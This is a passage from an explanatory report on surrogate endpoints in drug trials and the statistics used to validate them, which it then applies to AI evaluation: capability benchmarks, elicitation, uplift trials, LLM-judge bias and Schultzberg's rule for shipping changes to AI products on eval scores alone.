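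Viral load probably held for two reasons. The virus causes the disease, so few routes to the outcome bypass it, and untreated HIV infection usually kills, so the benefit of suppressing the virus is very large. Many antiviral drugs are toxic, but the toxicity would have to be extreme to cancel a benefit of that size. The size of the benefit matters for any surrogate, because a reversal occurs only when a drug's direct harm outweighs the benefit gained through the surrogate. CAST's patients had a risk of death of a few per cent a year, so the drugs could do them little good and a moderate harm was enough to outweigh it. Surrogates should be most reliable across drug classes when the disease is severe and the treatment strongly affects its cause, and least reliable in prevention, where most patients would have stayed well anyway.

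Most writing on the subject draws on a short list of failures and leaves out the surrogates that gave the right answer, so it doesn't show how often surrogates fail. The cases also become less accurate with repetition. For example, *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* gives eye pressure as an example of a well-established surrogate, and the trials support it. In a British placebo-controlled trial of 516 people, the field of vision deteriorated within two years in 15.2 per cent of those given the pressure-lowering drug latanoprost, compared with 25.6 per cent of those given a placebo. But the review of gene therapy markers includes glaucoma among its failures, on the ground that lowering eye pressure did not protect patients' sight.

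Reversals may also be undercounted, because they come to light only if somebody later runs a trial that measures the outcome, and for many drugs nobody does. If the doctors who objected to CAST had prevailed, flecainide might still count as a success for the strategy of suppressing extra heartbeats. So we can't tell from the number of known reversals how common they are.

### How many accepted surrogates have trial-level support?

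Surveys that start from all accepted surrogates can show what share of them have supporting evidence. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), the epidemiologist Joshua Wallach and colleagues took 37 surrogates from the FDA's list, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for pooled analyses of their trial-level association with a clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the 37 surrogates (59 per cent). For the other 15, they found 54 analyses covering 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome. Correlations were reported for 59 of these pairs, and 10 had a correlation of at least 0.85, which the researchers classed as high strength.

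The research is concentrated on a few diseases. Craven (2024), in *Study*, reports 11 analyses for high cholesterol, 10 for high blood pressure and 9 for type 2 diabetes, compared with 2 each for gout, HIV and chronic kidney disease. Joseph Ross, the survey's senior author, told Craven that some surrogates, such as the volume of air a patient with chronic lung disease can breathe out in one second, are strong, but that many others lack comparable evidence.

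A surrogate that lacks a pooled analysis is not necessarily bad, since a rare disease may have too few trials to pool. The standard for a strong surrogate is also strict. It requires a correlation of 0.85, which means the surrogate explains 72 per cent of the variation. Hip density meets this standard for spinal fractures at 24 months but just misses it for all clinical fractures. Diastolic blood pressure explains only 58 per cent for stroke, by the Institute for Progress's figure, yet few doctors would give it up as a surrogate. A high correlation across pooled trials also need not hold for every drug class, since a class with two of 40 trials barely affects the overall correlation.

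Cancer surrogates have been studied more, with weaker results. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Walia, Haslam and Prasad, 2022) identified 15 FDA analyses that related a surrogate to overall survival. Ten measured association at the trial level, and five only at the individual level. Only one showed a strong correlation, of 0.93, between the time without relapse or other failure and overall survival, in eight trials of intensive chemotherapy for acute myeloid leukaemia.

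These analyses also show roughly how much the mix of drugs matters. Progression-free survival had a correlation of 0.27 with overall survival in 13 melanoma trials that mixed immunotherapy with drugs aimed at particular mutations. In 13 lung cancer trials of a single type of immunotherapy, sometimes combined with other drugs, the correlation was 0.83. That fits the idea that surrogates work better within a class. But analyses of the same type of immunotherapy across four cancers gave correlations of only 0.36 and 0.51, so the disease matters at least as much. With so few trials in each analysis, some of the spread must be due to chance.

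Correlations with survival may also be low because patients in a control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which shrinks the difference in survival between the arms even if the drug works. Walia and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction, because 13 of the 15 analyses used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA, which often include the most favourable results.

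The FDA nevertheless relies on these endpoints more than before, especially the weaker ones. Tumour shrinkage was the main measure for 10 per cent of cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2010 and 42.6 per cent from 2021 to 2025, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, a guide for doctors, warns against trusting tumour shrinkage merely because patients who respond live longer. Across 13 immunotherapy trials that Walia and colleagues list, the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour shrinkage and its effect on survival was 0.36.

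Drugs approved on a weak cancer surrogate usually fail to deliver the expected benefit. The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Further trials found no improvement in survival or quality of life, and the agency began to withdraw the approval in 2010. Patients had borne the side effects and the cost without a detectable improvement in either outcome, but the trials did not show that the drug shortened their lives.

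## How can one estimate whether a surrogate will hold for a new treatment?

To forecast how a new drug will affect patients, a regulator needs the likely size of the effect and a margin of error, and a correlation from past trials provides neither. These usually come from a meta-analysis of completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

### A line through past trials

1. Researchers draw the trial-level plot, with one dot for each completed trial and the effect on the outcome on the vertical axis.
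2. They fit a straight line: effect on outcome = intercept + slope × effect on surrogate + residual.
3. They calculate the trial-level R-squared, which is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for.
4. For a new trial that measured only the surrogate, they read the predicted effect on the outcome off the line and put a prediction interval around it.

In the 66 kidney trials that Taylor and colleagues discuss, the surrogate is the yearly decline in filtering rate. The effect on the outcome is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which compares how fast kidney failure and similar events occur in the two arms. The slope of the line relating the effect on the outcome to the effect on the surrogate is −0.35, so a treatment that slows the decline by 0.75 units a year has a hazard ratio about 23 per cent lower than one that doesn't slow it.

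The intercept is the predicted effect on the outcome of a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged. If it isn't zero, the past treatments helped or harmed patients on average by a route that the surrogate missed. In the kidney trials it is −0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.01), so a treatment with no effect on filtering would probably have a hazard ratio between 0.91 and 1.01. But an intercept near zero doesn't rule out such effects. Helpful and harmful ones may cancel out on average and show up as scatter around the line. Harm that grows in proportion to the effect on the surrogate changes the slope instead of the intercept.

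The scatter around the line limits how precise a prediction can be. Suppose that higher values are better, the intercept is 0, the slope is 0.5, and the residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A drug that raises the surrogate by 4 points should improve the outcome by 2 points, give or take 1.96 × 0.5, so the 95 per cent prediction interval runs from about 1 to 3. In practice the interval is wider, because there is also error in estimating the line. Adding trials reduces that error but not the scatter. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* reports Gail and colleagues' objection that, unless R-squared is exactly 1, the prediction remains uncertain however many patients the new trial enrols, whereas a trial that measures the outcome can keep reducing its error by enrolling more.

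R-squared also depends on which trials are pooled. In the invented example, it is 0.9 if the effects on the surrogate have a standard deviation of 3 points across trials, and 0.5 if they have a standard deviation of 1 point. The line, the scatter around it and the accuracy of a prediction are the same in both cases.

A very low trial-level R-squared is a warning that a surrogate may not hold for a new treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery. Patients with no tumour left at surgery later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the trial-level R-squared was only 0.03, so knowing how often a new drug cleared the tumour would barely have helped predict its effect on relapse or death.

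### Chance errors that look like a good surrogate

Each dot on the graph is an estimate, and the errors in its two coordinates are usually related. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) show in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* that this can create a false association. They simulated sets of ten screening trials with 20,000 people in each arm, using the number of late-stage cancers as the surrogate and deaths from cancer as the outcome. Screening had no effect on either in any trial, yet an ordinary regression found a statistically significant association in 94 per cent of the sets.

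This happens because most deaths occur in people with late-stage cancer, so an arm that has more late-stage cancers by chance also tends to have more deaths. The dots then fall along a line even though the screening had no effect. In another simulation, the effects of screening varied from trial to trial, but its effects on deaths were unrelated to its effects on late-stage cancer. The false-positive rate was 17 per cent, and it fell to 7 per cent when each arm had 100,000 people.

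A model that Daniels and Hughes published in 1997 deals with this by separating the estimates from the true effects. For each trial, let Y1 and Y2 be the estimated effects on the surrogate and the outcome, and let μ1 and μ2 be the true ones. Then

(Y1, Y2) ~ Normal with mean (μ1, μ2) and the trial's own correlated errors

μ2 ~ Normal(λ0 + λ1 × μ1, ψ²)

Here λ0 is the intercept, λ1 is the slope and ψ is the standard deviation of the residuals. The model represents the errors separately, so they do not count as evidence for the line. For an ideal surrogate, the slope would be nonzero and the intercept and ψ would both be zero.

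### The surrogate threshold effect

Regulators often need to know only whether a drug helps at all. In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which one can predict a benefit on the outcome at a stated confidence. It is the point where the edge of the prediction interval crosses zero. If the line is known exactly and the confidence is 95 per cent,

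threshold = (1.96 × ψ − λ0) / λ1

In the invented example that is 0.98 / 0.5, or about 2 points, so a drug that raises the surrogate by 3 points passes but one that raises it by 1 point does not.

According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, Germany's agency for assessing treatments, IQWiG, accepts a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of the trial-level correlation is above 0.85, and draws no conclusion from it if the upper limit is below 0.7. For surrogates between these two cases, the agency checks whether the new drug's effect on the surrogate exceeds the surrogate threshold effect.

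*LDL-cholesterol differences predicted survival benefit in statin trials* (Johnson, Freemantle and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to 16 trials that compared a statin with placebo or no treatment. When LDL cholesterol differed between the arms by less than 1.5 mmol/L (about 58 mg/dL), the model's prediction interval for overall survival in the next trial included the possibility of no benefit. The threshold for deaths from cardiovascular disease was 1.4 mmol/L, though reductions smaller than these thresholds could still save lives.

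A later analysis of 20 statin trials with 194,686 participants, *Trial-level surrogacy of non-high-density and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol reduction* (2025), put the threshold for major cardiovascular events at 0.76 mmol/L, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.69. It also found an R-squared of only 0 to 0.1 and concluded that drug trials should not use LDL as pivotal evidence. A threshold can exist despite the low R-squared because statins reduced events on average across the trials, so the regression can predict a benefit even if the size of the fall in LDL adds little to the prediction. The R-squared may be low partly because the trials were similar, as in the invented example, and we can infer little from it about comparisons between a statin and a drug that barely changes LDL.

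Whatever its correct value, the threshold applies only to statins, because the intercept, slope and scatter all come from statin trials and so reflect only the side effects of statins. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.5 mmol/L, so it would have failed the 1.5 mmol/L test, but only because its effect on LDL was too small. A drug with the same toxicity and a large enough effect on LDL would have passed, even if the toxicity outweighed the benefit. Evolocumab lowered LDL by about 1.4 mmol/L, just short of the threshold, yet its trial detected no reduction in deaths. New trials can also differ from the statin trials in length, which may explain this result, since patients in the evolocumab trial were followed for only about two years, compared with nearly five in a typical statin trial.

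### Letting the line differ between drug classes

If one line doesn't fit every class, researchers can fit a separate line to each, but most classes have too few trials for that. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships*, developed a compromise. Each class j has its own line, but the lines are related:

μ2 ~ Normal(λ0j + λ1j × μ1, ψj²)

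λ0j ~ Normal(β0, ξ0²)

λ1j ~ Normal(β1, ξ1²)

The intercepts of the classes vary around an average β0 with a standard deviation of ξ0, and the slopes vary around β1 with a standard deviation of ξ1. The model estimates both standard deviations from the data. If the classes look alike, the model pulls their lines close together, which statisticians call borrowing. A class with few trials moves furthest towards the average.

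Papanikos and colleagues also built a version for when one class may differ too much from the others to share a distribution with them. For each class, the model switches between a slope drawn from the common distribution and a separate slope with almost no prior restriction. The share of the time it uses the common distribution measures how much information that class borrows from the others.

Papanikos and colleagues tested both versions on advanced colorectal cancer. Progression-free survival had predicted overall survival well in trials of modern chemotherapy, but less well in a later analysis that included newer kinds of drug. They used 35 trials from that later analysis, covering three classes of treatment: chemotherapy, anti-EGFR drugs, which block a growth signal, and anti-angiogenic drugs, which stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. The table gives the slope for predicting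 overall survival from progression-free survival, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Class | Trials | Each class alone | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) |
| Anti-EGFR | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.64) |
| Anti-angiogenic | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.69) |

Both effects are measured as logarithms of hazard ratios. With a slope of 0.32, a chemotherapy drug that cut the rate of progression or death by 30 per cent would be expected to cut the death rate by about 11 per cent. Borrowing hardly changed the result for chemotherapy, which had the most trials. It halved the width of the interval for anti-EGFR drugs, but the interval still included zero, so the surrogate remained unproven for that class. The prediction intervals shrank much less, by 14 per cent for anti-EGFR drugs and 5 per cent overall.

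Borrowing caused some problems when the researchers tried to predict progression-free survival from tumour shrinkage. The slopes here should be negative, because more shrinkage should go with slower progression. On its own, the anti-EGFR class had a slope of −0.14, with an interval that just included zero. With borrowing, the slope was −0.19 and the interval excluded zero, so tumour shrinkage now counted as a surrogate for these drugs, even though the interval had only moved towards the other classes and was no narrower. The anti-angiogenic slope, the steepest of the three, flattened from −0.79 to −0.67, and the typical prediction error for that class rose from 0.145 to 0.206.

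The version of the model meant to prevent excessive borrowing hardly helped. It began with a 50 per cent probability that each class belonged with the others and ended with 93 to 97 per cent, even for the anti-angiogenic drugs, whose slope was three times that of chemotherapy. Three classes are probably too few to show that one is an outlier. In simulations with five classes, one of which had a slope less than half that of the others, the model still borrowed from the other classes to estimate the odd one 56 per cent of the time when every class had 16 trials and 31 per cent when every class had eight. The protection was weakest when there were few data on the odd class. With only four trials in that class, the model borrowed 80 per cent of the time.

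### The probability of a reversal

None of these methods directly gives the chance of a surrogate paradox. In *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings* (2015), Michael Elliott and colleagues calculate it by treating each trial's true effects on the surrogate and the outcome as a random draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution, which they estimate from past trials. The probability of a paradox in the next trial is the share of that distribution where the effect on the surrogate is positive and the effect on the outcome is negative.

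The chance of a paradox depends on the average effects as well as the correlation. Suppose that the effects on the surrogate average 3 across trials, the effects on the outcome average 1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The next trial then has about a 16 per cent chance of a paradox. If the effects on the outcome average 3 instead, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, even with a correlation of only 0.2, because hardly any treatment of this kind harms patients.

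The 16 per cent applies before the new trial has any results. Once it has measured an effect of s on the surrogate, the chance of harm follows from the conditional distribution, for which Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give the formula. If we ignore the sampling error in s, it is

P(harm | s) = Φ( −[m_Y + r × (sd_Y / sd_S) × (s − m_S)] / [sd_Y × √(1 − r²)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m_S and m_Y are the average effects, sd_S and sd_Y are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the chance of harm is about 1 per cent if s is 3 but 41 per cent if s is 2. To keep it at or below 5 per cent, s has to be at least 2.7, which is a surrogate threshold effect expressed as a probability.

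Shafie Khorassani and colleagues let the average effects vary with patients' characteristics, such as age. If the average effect on the outcome were 0.5 instead of 1 in older patients, the chance of a paradox among them would be about 31 per cent, and a trial that enrolled mostly older people would have a higher chance of a paradox than the pooled estimate. The calculation is simple if age changes the effects by the same amount in every trial. If it doesn't, the model needs extra variances and correlations for each characteristic, so in practice it can include only a few.

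### How far the old relationship can shift

Elliott's method needs many past trials. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* covers the case where there is only one. Its procedure has four steps:

1. From the old trial, estimate the average outcome at each value of the surrogate, which gives one curve for treated patients and one for untreated patients.
2. Bend both curves at random. In the main version the bends come from a Gaussian process, a way of generating smooth random curves. One setting, σ², controls how large the bends are, and another, θ, controls how gradually they change along the surrogate scale.
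3. Put the new trial's surrogate readings into the bent curves, average the resulting outcomes in each arm and take the difference.
4. Repeat this several hundred times.

The resilience probability is the share of repetitions in which the treatment does harm, so despite the name, a low value is reassuring. The resilience bound is a low percentile of the simulated effects, here the 10th. The resilience set contains the values of σ² and θ for which the bound is at least zero.

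The paper applies these measures to two HIV trials, each of which compared three drugs with two. The surrogate is the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the outcome is the change in viral load, which is itself a surrogate in other studies. The old trial had data on both for 830 patients, while the new trial had only CD4 counts, for 352 patients. With σ² at 1.25 and θ at 2, the resilience probability was 0.014 and the bound was 0.41, so a reversal looked unlikely.

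But the researchers chose those two settings, and a single earlier trial cannot show whether they are right. Because the simulated effects follow a normal curve, we can estimate from the reported figures that if the bends were roughly 1.7 times as large, the bound would fall to zero and the probability of harm would rise to about 10 per cent. The paper reports a negative bound when both settings are 5.

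If there are several past trials, one can estimate the size of the bends from how much the curves differed from one trial to another, as Hsiao and Parast do. In one of their simulations with ten past trials, the true chance of a paradox was 7.8 per cent. Their method's estimates averaged 8.2 per cent and those from Elliott's method averaged 37.5 per cent, though they point out that the simulated data did not meet Elliott's assumptions.

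Hsiao and Parast's example with real data is less convincing. They took data from trials of two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol, and treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial. The surrogate was a short symptom scale and the outcome was a longer one. They then held out two psychiatrists. The method gave a probability of a paradox of 0.15 for the one whose results showed a paradox and 0.02 for the one whose results did not. They conclude that the method can tell the two situations apart, but the standard errors were 0.35 and 0.31, far larger than the difference between the estimates. The paradox may have been chance, since some psychiatrists treated as few as six patients per arm and the two scales measure many of the same symptoms.

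The distributionally robust method of Liu and colleagues, which allows for the unknown pairing of outcomes, can also adjust for a new population with a different mix of ages or disease severity. It assumes that patients with the same characteristics would have the same distribution of surrogate readings and outcomes, with and without treatment, in both populations. This assumption is plausible when doctors give the same drug to different patients, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for a different drug.

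### A drug class with no past trials

When a drug class has no outcome trials, each method replaces the missing evidence about its direct effect with an assumption:

| Method | Assumption about the new class |
|---|---|
| One line or threshold for all trials | Its trials scatter around the same line as past trials |
| A separate line for each class | None, so the method gives no prediction |
| Related lines for each class | Its line comes from the same distribution as the lines of past classes |
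| Elliott's probability | Its two effects come from the same normal distribution as past trials |
| Resilience with one past trial | Its curves differ from the old ones by no more than the analyst's settings allow |
| Resilience with several past trials | Its curves vary around the same average as past curves, and by as much |
| Distributionally robust method | Similar patients respond just as they did to the old treatment |

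Collier, Haaland and colleagues (2024) set out the choice between the three kinds of line in *Comparing Bayesian hierarchical meta-regression methods and evaluating the influence of priors*. Their preferred model uses related lines. It also lets the amount of scatter vary between classes but links these amounts, which Papanikos and colleagues' model leaves unlinked. Collier, Haaland and colleagues' model can therefore estimate a complete line for a class with no data.

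We can see what this does to a prediction by returning to the invented surrogate with a slope of 0.5 and a residual standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose that the classes have intercepts with a standard deviation of 1 and slopes with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a drug from a new class that raises the surrogate by 4 points, the variance of the predicted effect is

1² + (4 × 0.2)² + 0.5² = 1.89

The standard deviation is therefore about 1.4. The best guess is still an improvement of 2 points, but the interval now runs from −0.7 to 4.7 instead of from 1 to 3. The chance of harm is about 7 per cent. The surrogate threshold effect rises from 2 points to about 7. If the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be no threshold, because a larger effect on the surrogate would widen the interval faster than it raised the prediction.

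This calculation treats the spread between classes as known. With three classes, as in the colorectal analysis, the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one, even if we knew each class's line exactly. The width of the interval then depends largely on prior assumptions. Collier and colleagues found that tighter priors could give more precise predictions for a class with no trials, but that extra precision is only as reliable as the analyst's judgement in choosing the priors. In Papanikos and colleagues' switching model, a class with no trials would keep its prior odds of belonging with the others, which the researchers set at even.

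All of these models also assume that the new class is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it is no more likely to be worse than to be better. In the Gaussian-process version of resilience, for example, the random bends average zero, so if the old curves predict a benefit, the probability of harm cannot exceed 50 per cent, however large the bends are. But developers often know something about a new mechanism. Small trials of torcetrapib had already shown that it raised blood pressure, and a model that treated it as one more cholesterol drug would have left this out.

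The HIV example also involves a change of drug class, although the paper does not discuss it. The third drug was the protease inhibitor indinavir in the old trial and nevirapine, which blocks a different viral enzyme, in the new one. The reassuring probability of 0.014 therefore depends on the chosen settings being wide enough to cover that change. They may well be, because HIV surrogates have held up well across drug classes, but that is medical knowledge from outside the two trials.

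Researchers could test exchangeability by leaving out one class of treatment at a time and predicting its results from the others. Papanikos and colleagues left out one trial at a time, so their model could still use other trials of the same class. The kidney data would suit the stricter test better than most because they cover 17 interventions in four groups of diseases (Odler and Fu, 2024, *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*). If a surrogate predicted each intervention's results from the other 16, there would be much better reason to expect it to work for a new one.

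### What a wide interval tells a decision-maker

The expected effect is a clear benefit, and an interval from −0.7 to 4.7 is not evidence that the drug is harmful. A 7 per cent chance of harm might be acceptable for a fatal disease with no other treatment, but it would be much harder to accept for a drug that millions of healthy people would take for years. The interval also doesn't show how much harm the new class could do through a kind of side effect that no past class had, because the model has no data on such effects.

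Which research would narrow the prediction interval depends on where the uncertainty comes from. In the example, differences between classes account for 1.64 of the total variance of 1.89. An outcome trial in the new class would reduce that part, but measuring the surrogate in more patients or running more trials of the old classes would not. Suppose such a trial measures one drug's effect on the outcome with a standard error of 0.5. The prediction interval for a second drug in the class with the same effect on the surrogate would then extend 1.6 points either side of the best guess instead of 2.7. If the trial found the expected improvement of 2 points, that interval would exclude harm.

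Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence already requires companies to explore and quantify the uncertainty in the link between a surrogate and survival or quality of life, according to guidance quoted by Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*. Weir and Taylor recommend that agencies include that uncertainty in a formal analysis of whether to pay for a drug, and make more use of conditional approvals, which agencies reassess when a trial has measured the outcome. For a new drug class, such an approval makes sense only if the outcome trial takes place, because surrogate data cannot settle whether the drug improves the outcome.

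## What are the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome when an AI system is tested?

AI developers also have to make decisions about a product before they can observe its effects. Before releasing a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a developer may want to know whether it could help criminals break into a company's computers. The developer runs a test, such as Cybench, a set of hacking exercises of varying difficulty, and treats the score as a sign of what criminals could do with the model. Such a test is a capability proxy, because its score stands in for an AI system's ability to do, or help with, something harmful in the world.

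The score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. They might let the model run commands on a computer, pick the best of many answers it generates, or have several copies criticise one another's work. According to the British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, these techniques can improve performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power would. A score therefore measures a model together with a way of using it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

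A model with a high score may still add little to what people can already do with a search engine. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. Researchers often measure it in a randomised trial that gives one group an AI system and the other only basic internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) explains that it is hard to keep the control group from using AI, because search engines now include it and participants can use commercial AI tools at home. OpenAI has also used "uplift" to mean differences between versions of a model, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

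A model can score very high on a test without helping the people who use it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a trial in which people used language models to identify medical conditions. When the models received complete case descriptions written by doctors, they named the right condition 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the models got it right 34 per cent of the time, no better than people without them. The models' accuracy fell to 83 per cent when patients wrote the questions and to 64 per cent when the exchange ran over several messages. A better test could reproduce both drops. The remaining drop, from 64 to 34 per cent, depends on what people do with the advice, which no test of the model alone can measure.

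### From drug trials to AI systems

The vocabulary of drug trials carries over like this:

| | Drug trial | Change to an AI product | Test for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A drug | A new prompt, model or training method | A new model, training method or safeguard |
| Surrogate | Blood pressure | Score on sample tasks | Score on hacking exercises |
| True outcome | Strokes | Whether users get what they need | Harm that people do with the system |
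| One dot on the trial-level plot | One trial | One change | One change, if anyone knew the outcome |

The column on AI products follows Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which applies the medical theory of surrogates to tests of AI systems. The column on dangerous capabilities is this report's extension of that paper.

The treatment is a change to the system. The surrogate is the test score, which has to predict the effect of that change but not the system's absolute performance. In the medical trial, the score was 61 points higher than people's actual performance. But if that gap were the same for every model, a 5-point gain on the test would still mean a 5-point gain in use, and a developer could choose between models by their scores.

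Researchers who study tests usually ask whether a test is valid, a concept from psychology and education. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, set out five kinds of validity for AI tests:

- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: the score agrees with an accepted standard or predicts later outcomes.
- Construct validity: the test measures the concept it is meant to measure.
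- External validity: the result holds in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the evaluation takes into account the real-world effects of using the test.

Salaudeen and colleagues stress that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook algebra but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert. Fleming and Powers made much the same point about surrogates in medicine.

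A test score can serve as a surrogate only if changes in the score predict changes in the outcome, which is a demanding form of criterion validity. Most AI testing supports a weaker inference, about how a model will do on new test items drawn at random from the same source. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the conditions for that inference are well established.

### Four kinds of evidence about a score

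Schultzberg, who works at the music company Spotify, uses the example of a customer-support chatbot. The score is the share of sample replies that resolve the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome is the share of real customers whose problem is solved without a human agent and who don't come back within seven days. The team could measure a change's effect on the outcome with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. The team wants to know when it can skip the test and rely on the score.

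Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which a score can be valid:

| Level | What researchers compare | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Individual replies | An automated judge agrees with human raters |
| Cross-system | Different models | Models with higher scores are also the ones people prefer |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | Score and outcome for the same user |
| Trial | Changes to the system | The effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome |

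Developers usually collect evidence at the output and cross-system levels. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gathered the results of 53 models on 56 tests to see whether tests that claim to measure the same concept agree. Prentice's condition applies at the unit level, but a team usually can't check it because the score comes from sample questions and the outcome from real customers. A team needs evidence at the trial level to justify skipping an experiment.

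Schultzberg proves that validity at the unit level and validity at the trial level are independent, so a score can have either without the other. Suppose that changes to a system come in four equally common kinds:

| Effect on the score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, and nothing confounds the relationship between the score and the outcome, so Prentice's main condition holds in every experiment. But a change that raises the score by 1 or 2 points is as likely to harm users as to help them.

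For the converse, suppose each change raises the outcome by exactly as much as it raises the score, but users' scores and outcomes otherwise vary independently. A change's effect on the score then perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But among users with the same score, those who received the change have better outcomes on average, so Prentice's condition fails in every experiment.

The four-row example is extreme because users with higher scores do worse in half the experiments. Anyone with outcome data would notice this. The example proves only that good evidence at one level cannot replace evidence at the other.

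### A rule for releasing, dropping or testing a change

To use trial-level evidence, the team needs a record of past changes with their measured effects on both the score and the outcome. Schultzberg fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to the true effects, as Elliott did for drug trials. For a new change, the team then calculates the probability that it fails to help users, given its effect on the score. If that probability is at most 10 per cent, the team ships the change, meaning that it releases it without an experiment. If the probability that the change helps is at most 10 per cent, the team kills it. Any other change goes to an A/B test. (The team can choose a limit other than 10 per cent.)

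Chance errors in the record make the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's invented figures for the chatbot, the trial-level R-squared is 0.6, but the raw estimates would give only 0.24. The method therefore subtracts the variance due to measurement error before fitting the distribution.

When the R-squared is 0.6, the team ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02. The 2.94-point threshold is a surrogate threshold effect. A change of that size has an expected gain in solved problems of about 0.28 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the chance of no benefit is 10 per cent. A change that raises the score by only 1 point has an expected gain of about 0.10 percentage points and about a 33 per cent chance of no benefit.

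Under the rule, the team ships 14 per cent of changes and drops 6 per cent, so even with a fairly good surrogate, four fifths still need an experiment. About 5 per cent of the shipped changes fail to help, which is below the limit because most of them exceed the threshold by some margin. If the R-squared were 0.3, the threshold would rise to 4.84 points and the team could ship fewer than 3 per cent of changes.

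### When the judge treats the two versions differently

Many developers use another language model, called a judge, to grade the replies, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge makes mistakes. In Schultzberg's example its sensitivity is 0.90, so it passes 90 per cent of good replies, and its specificity is 0.95, so it fails 95 per cent of bad ones. If these rates are the same for both versions, the judge shrinks every real difference by the same factor, 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A real gain of 2 points is then measured as a gain of 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

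But a judge may dislike the new version's style. Suppose that its sensitivity is 0.87 for the new version and still 0.90 for the old one, and that the real share of good replies rises from 63 to 65 per cent. Out of 10,000 replies from each version, the judge's decisions are:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good replies that pass | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Bad replies that pass | 185 | 175 |
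| All replies that pass | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The pass rate falls from 58.55 to 58.30 per cent, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Having the judge grade more replies would reduce random error but not this bias. If the team knew that the judge's accuracy differed by at most 3 points between versions, but not in which direction, the real effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. The team can correct the error by having people grade a sample of replies from both versions.

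The reverse error can happen just as easily. If the judge were 3 points more sensitive to the new version, a real loss of 2 points would look like a gain of about 0.1. Researchers have found that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which is one way this could happen. As with strontium ranelate and bone scans, the treatment changes both the measurement and the thing being measured.

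### Mixing different kinds of change

Combining different classes of change can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose that changes in one class have an average effect of −3 on both the score and the outcome, and changes in another have an average effect of +3 on both. Within each class, the two effects each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so the R-squared is zero. If a team pools equal numbers from the two classes, the gap between the class averages produces a covariance of 3 × 3 = 9 and raises each variance to 1 + 9 = 10. The pooled R-squared is

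9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

A high score then shows only the class a change belongs to, which the team already knew. It doesn't help the team pick the better changes within a class.

Schultzberg also simulated two classes of change, meant to resemble prompt adjustments and replacements of the whole model. The R-squared was 0.72 for prompt adjustments, 0.02 for model replacements and 0.27 when the two were pooled. With a 5 per cent limit, the pooled rule shipped about a tenth of the model replacements, and 10.6 per cent of those failed to help. A rule based only on model replacements would have sent them all to an experiment. Schultzberg therefore recommends that teams define the classes before they estimate anything and never pool across them.

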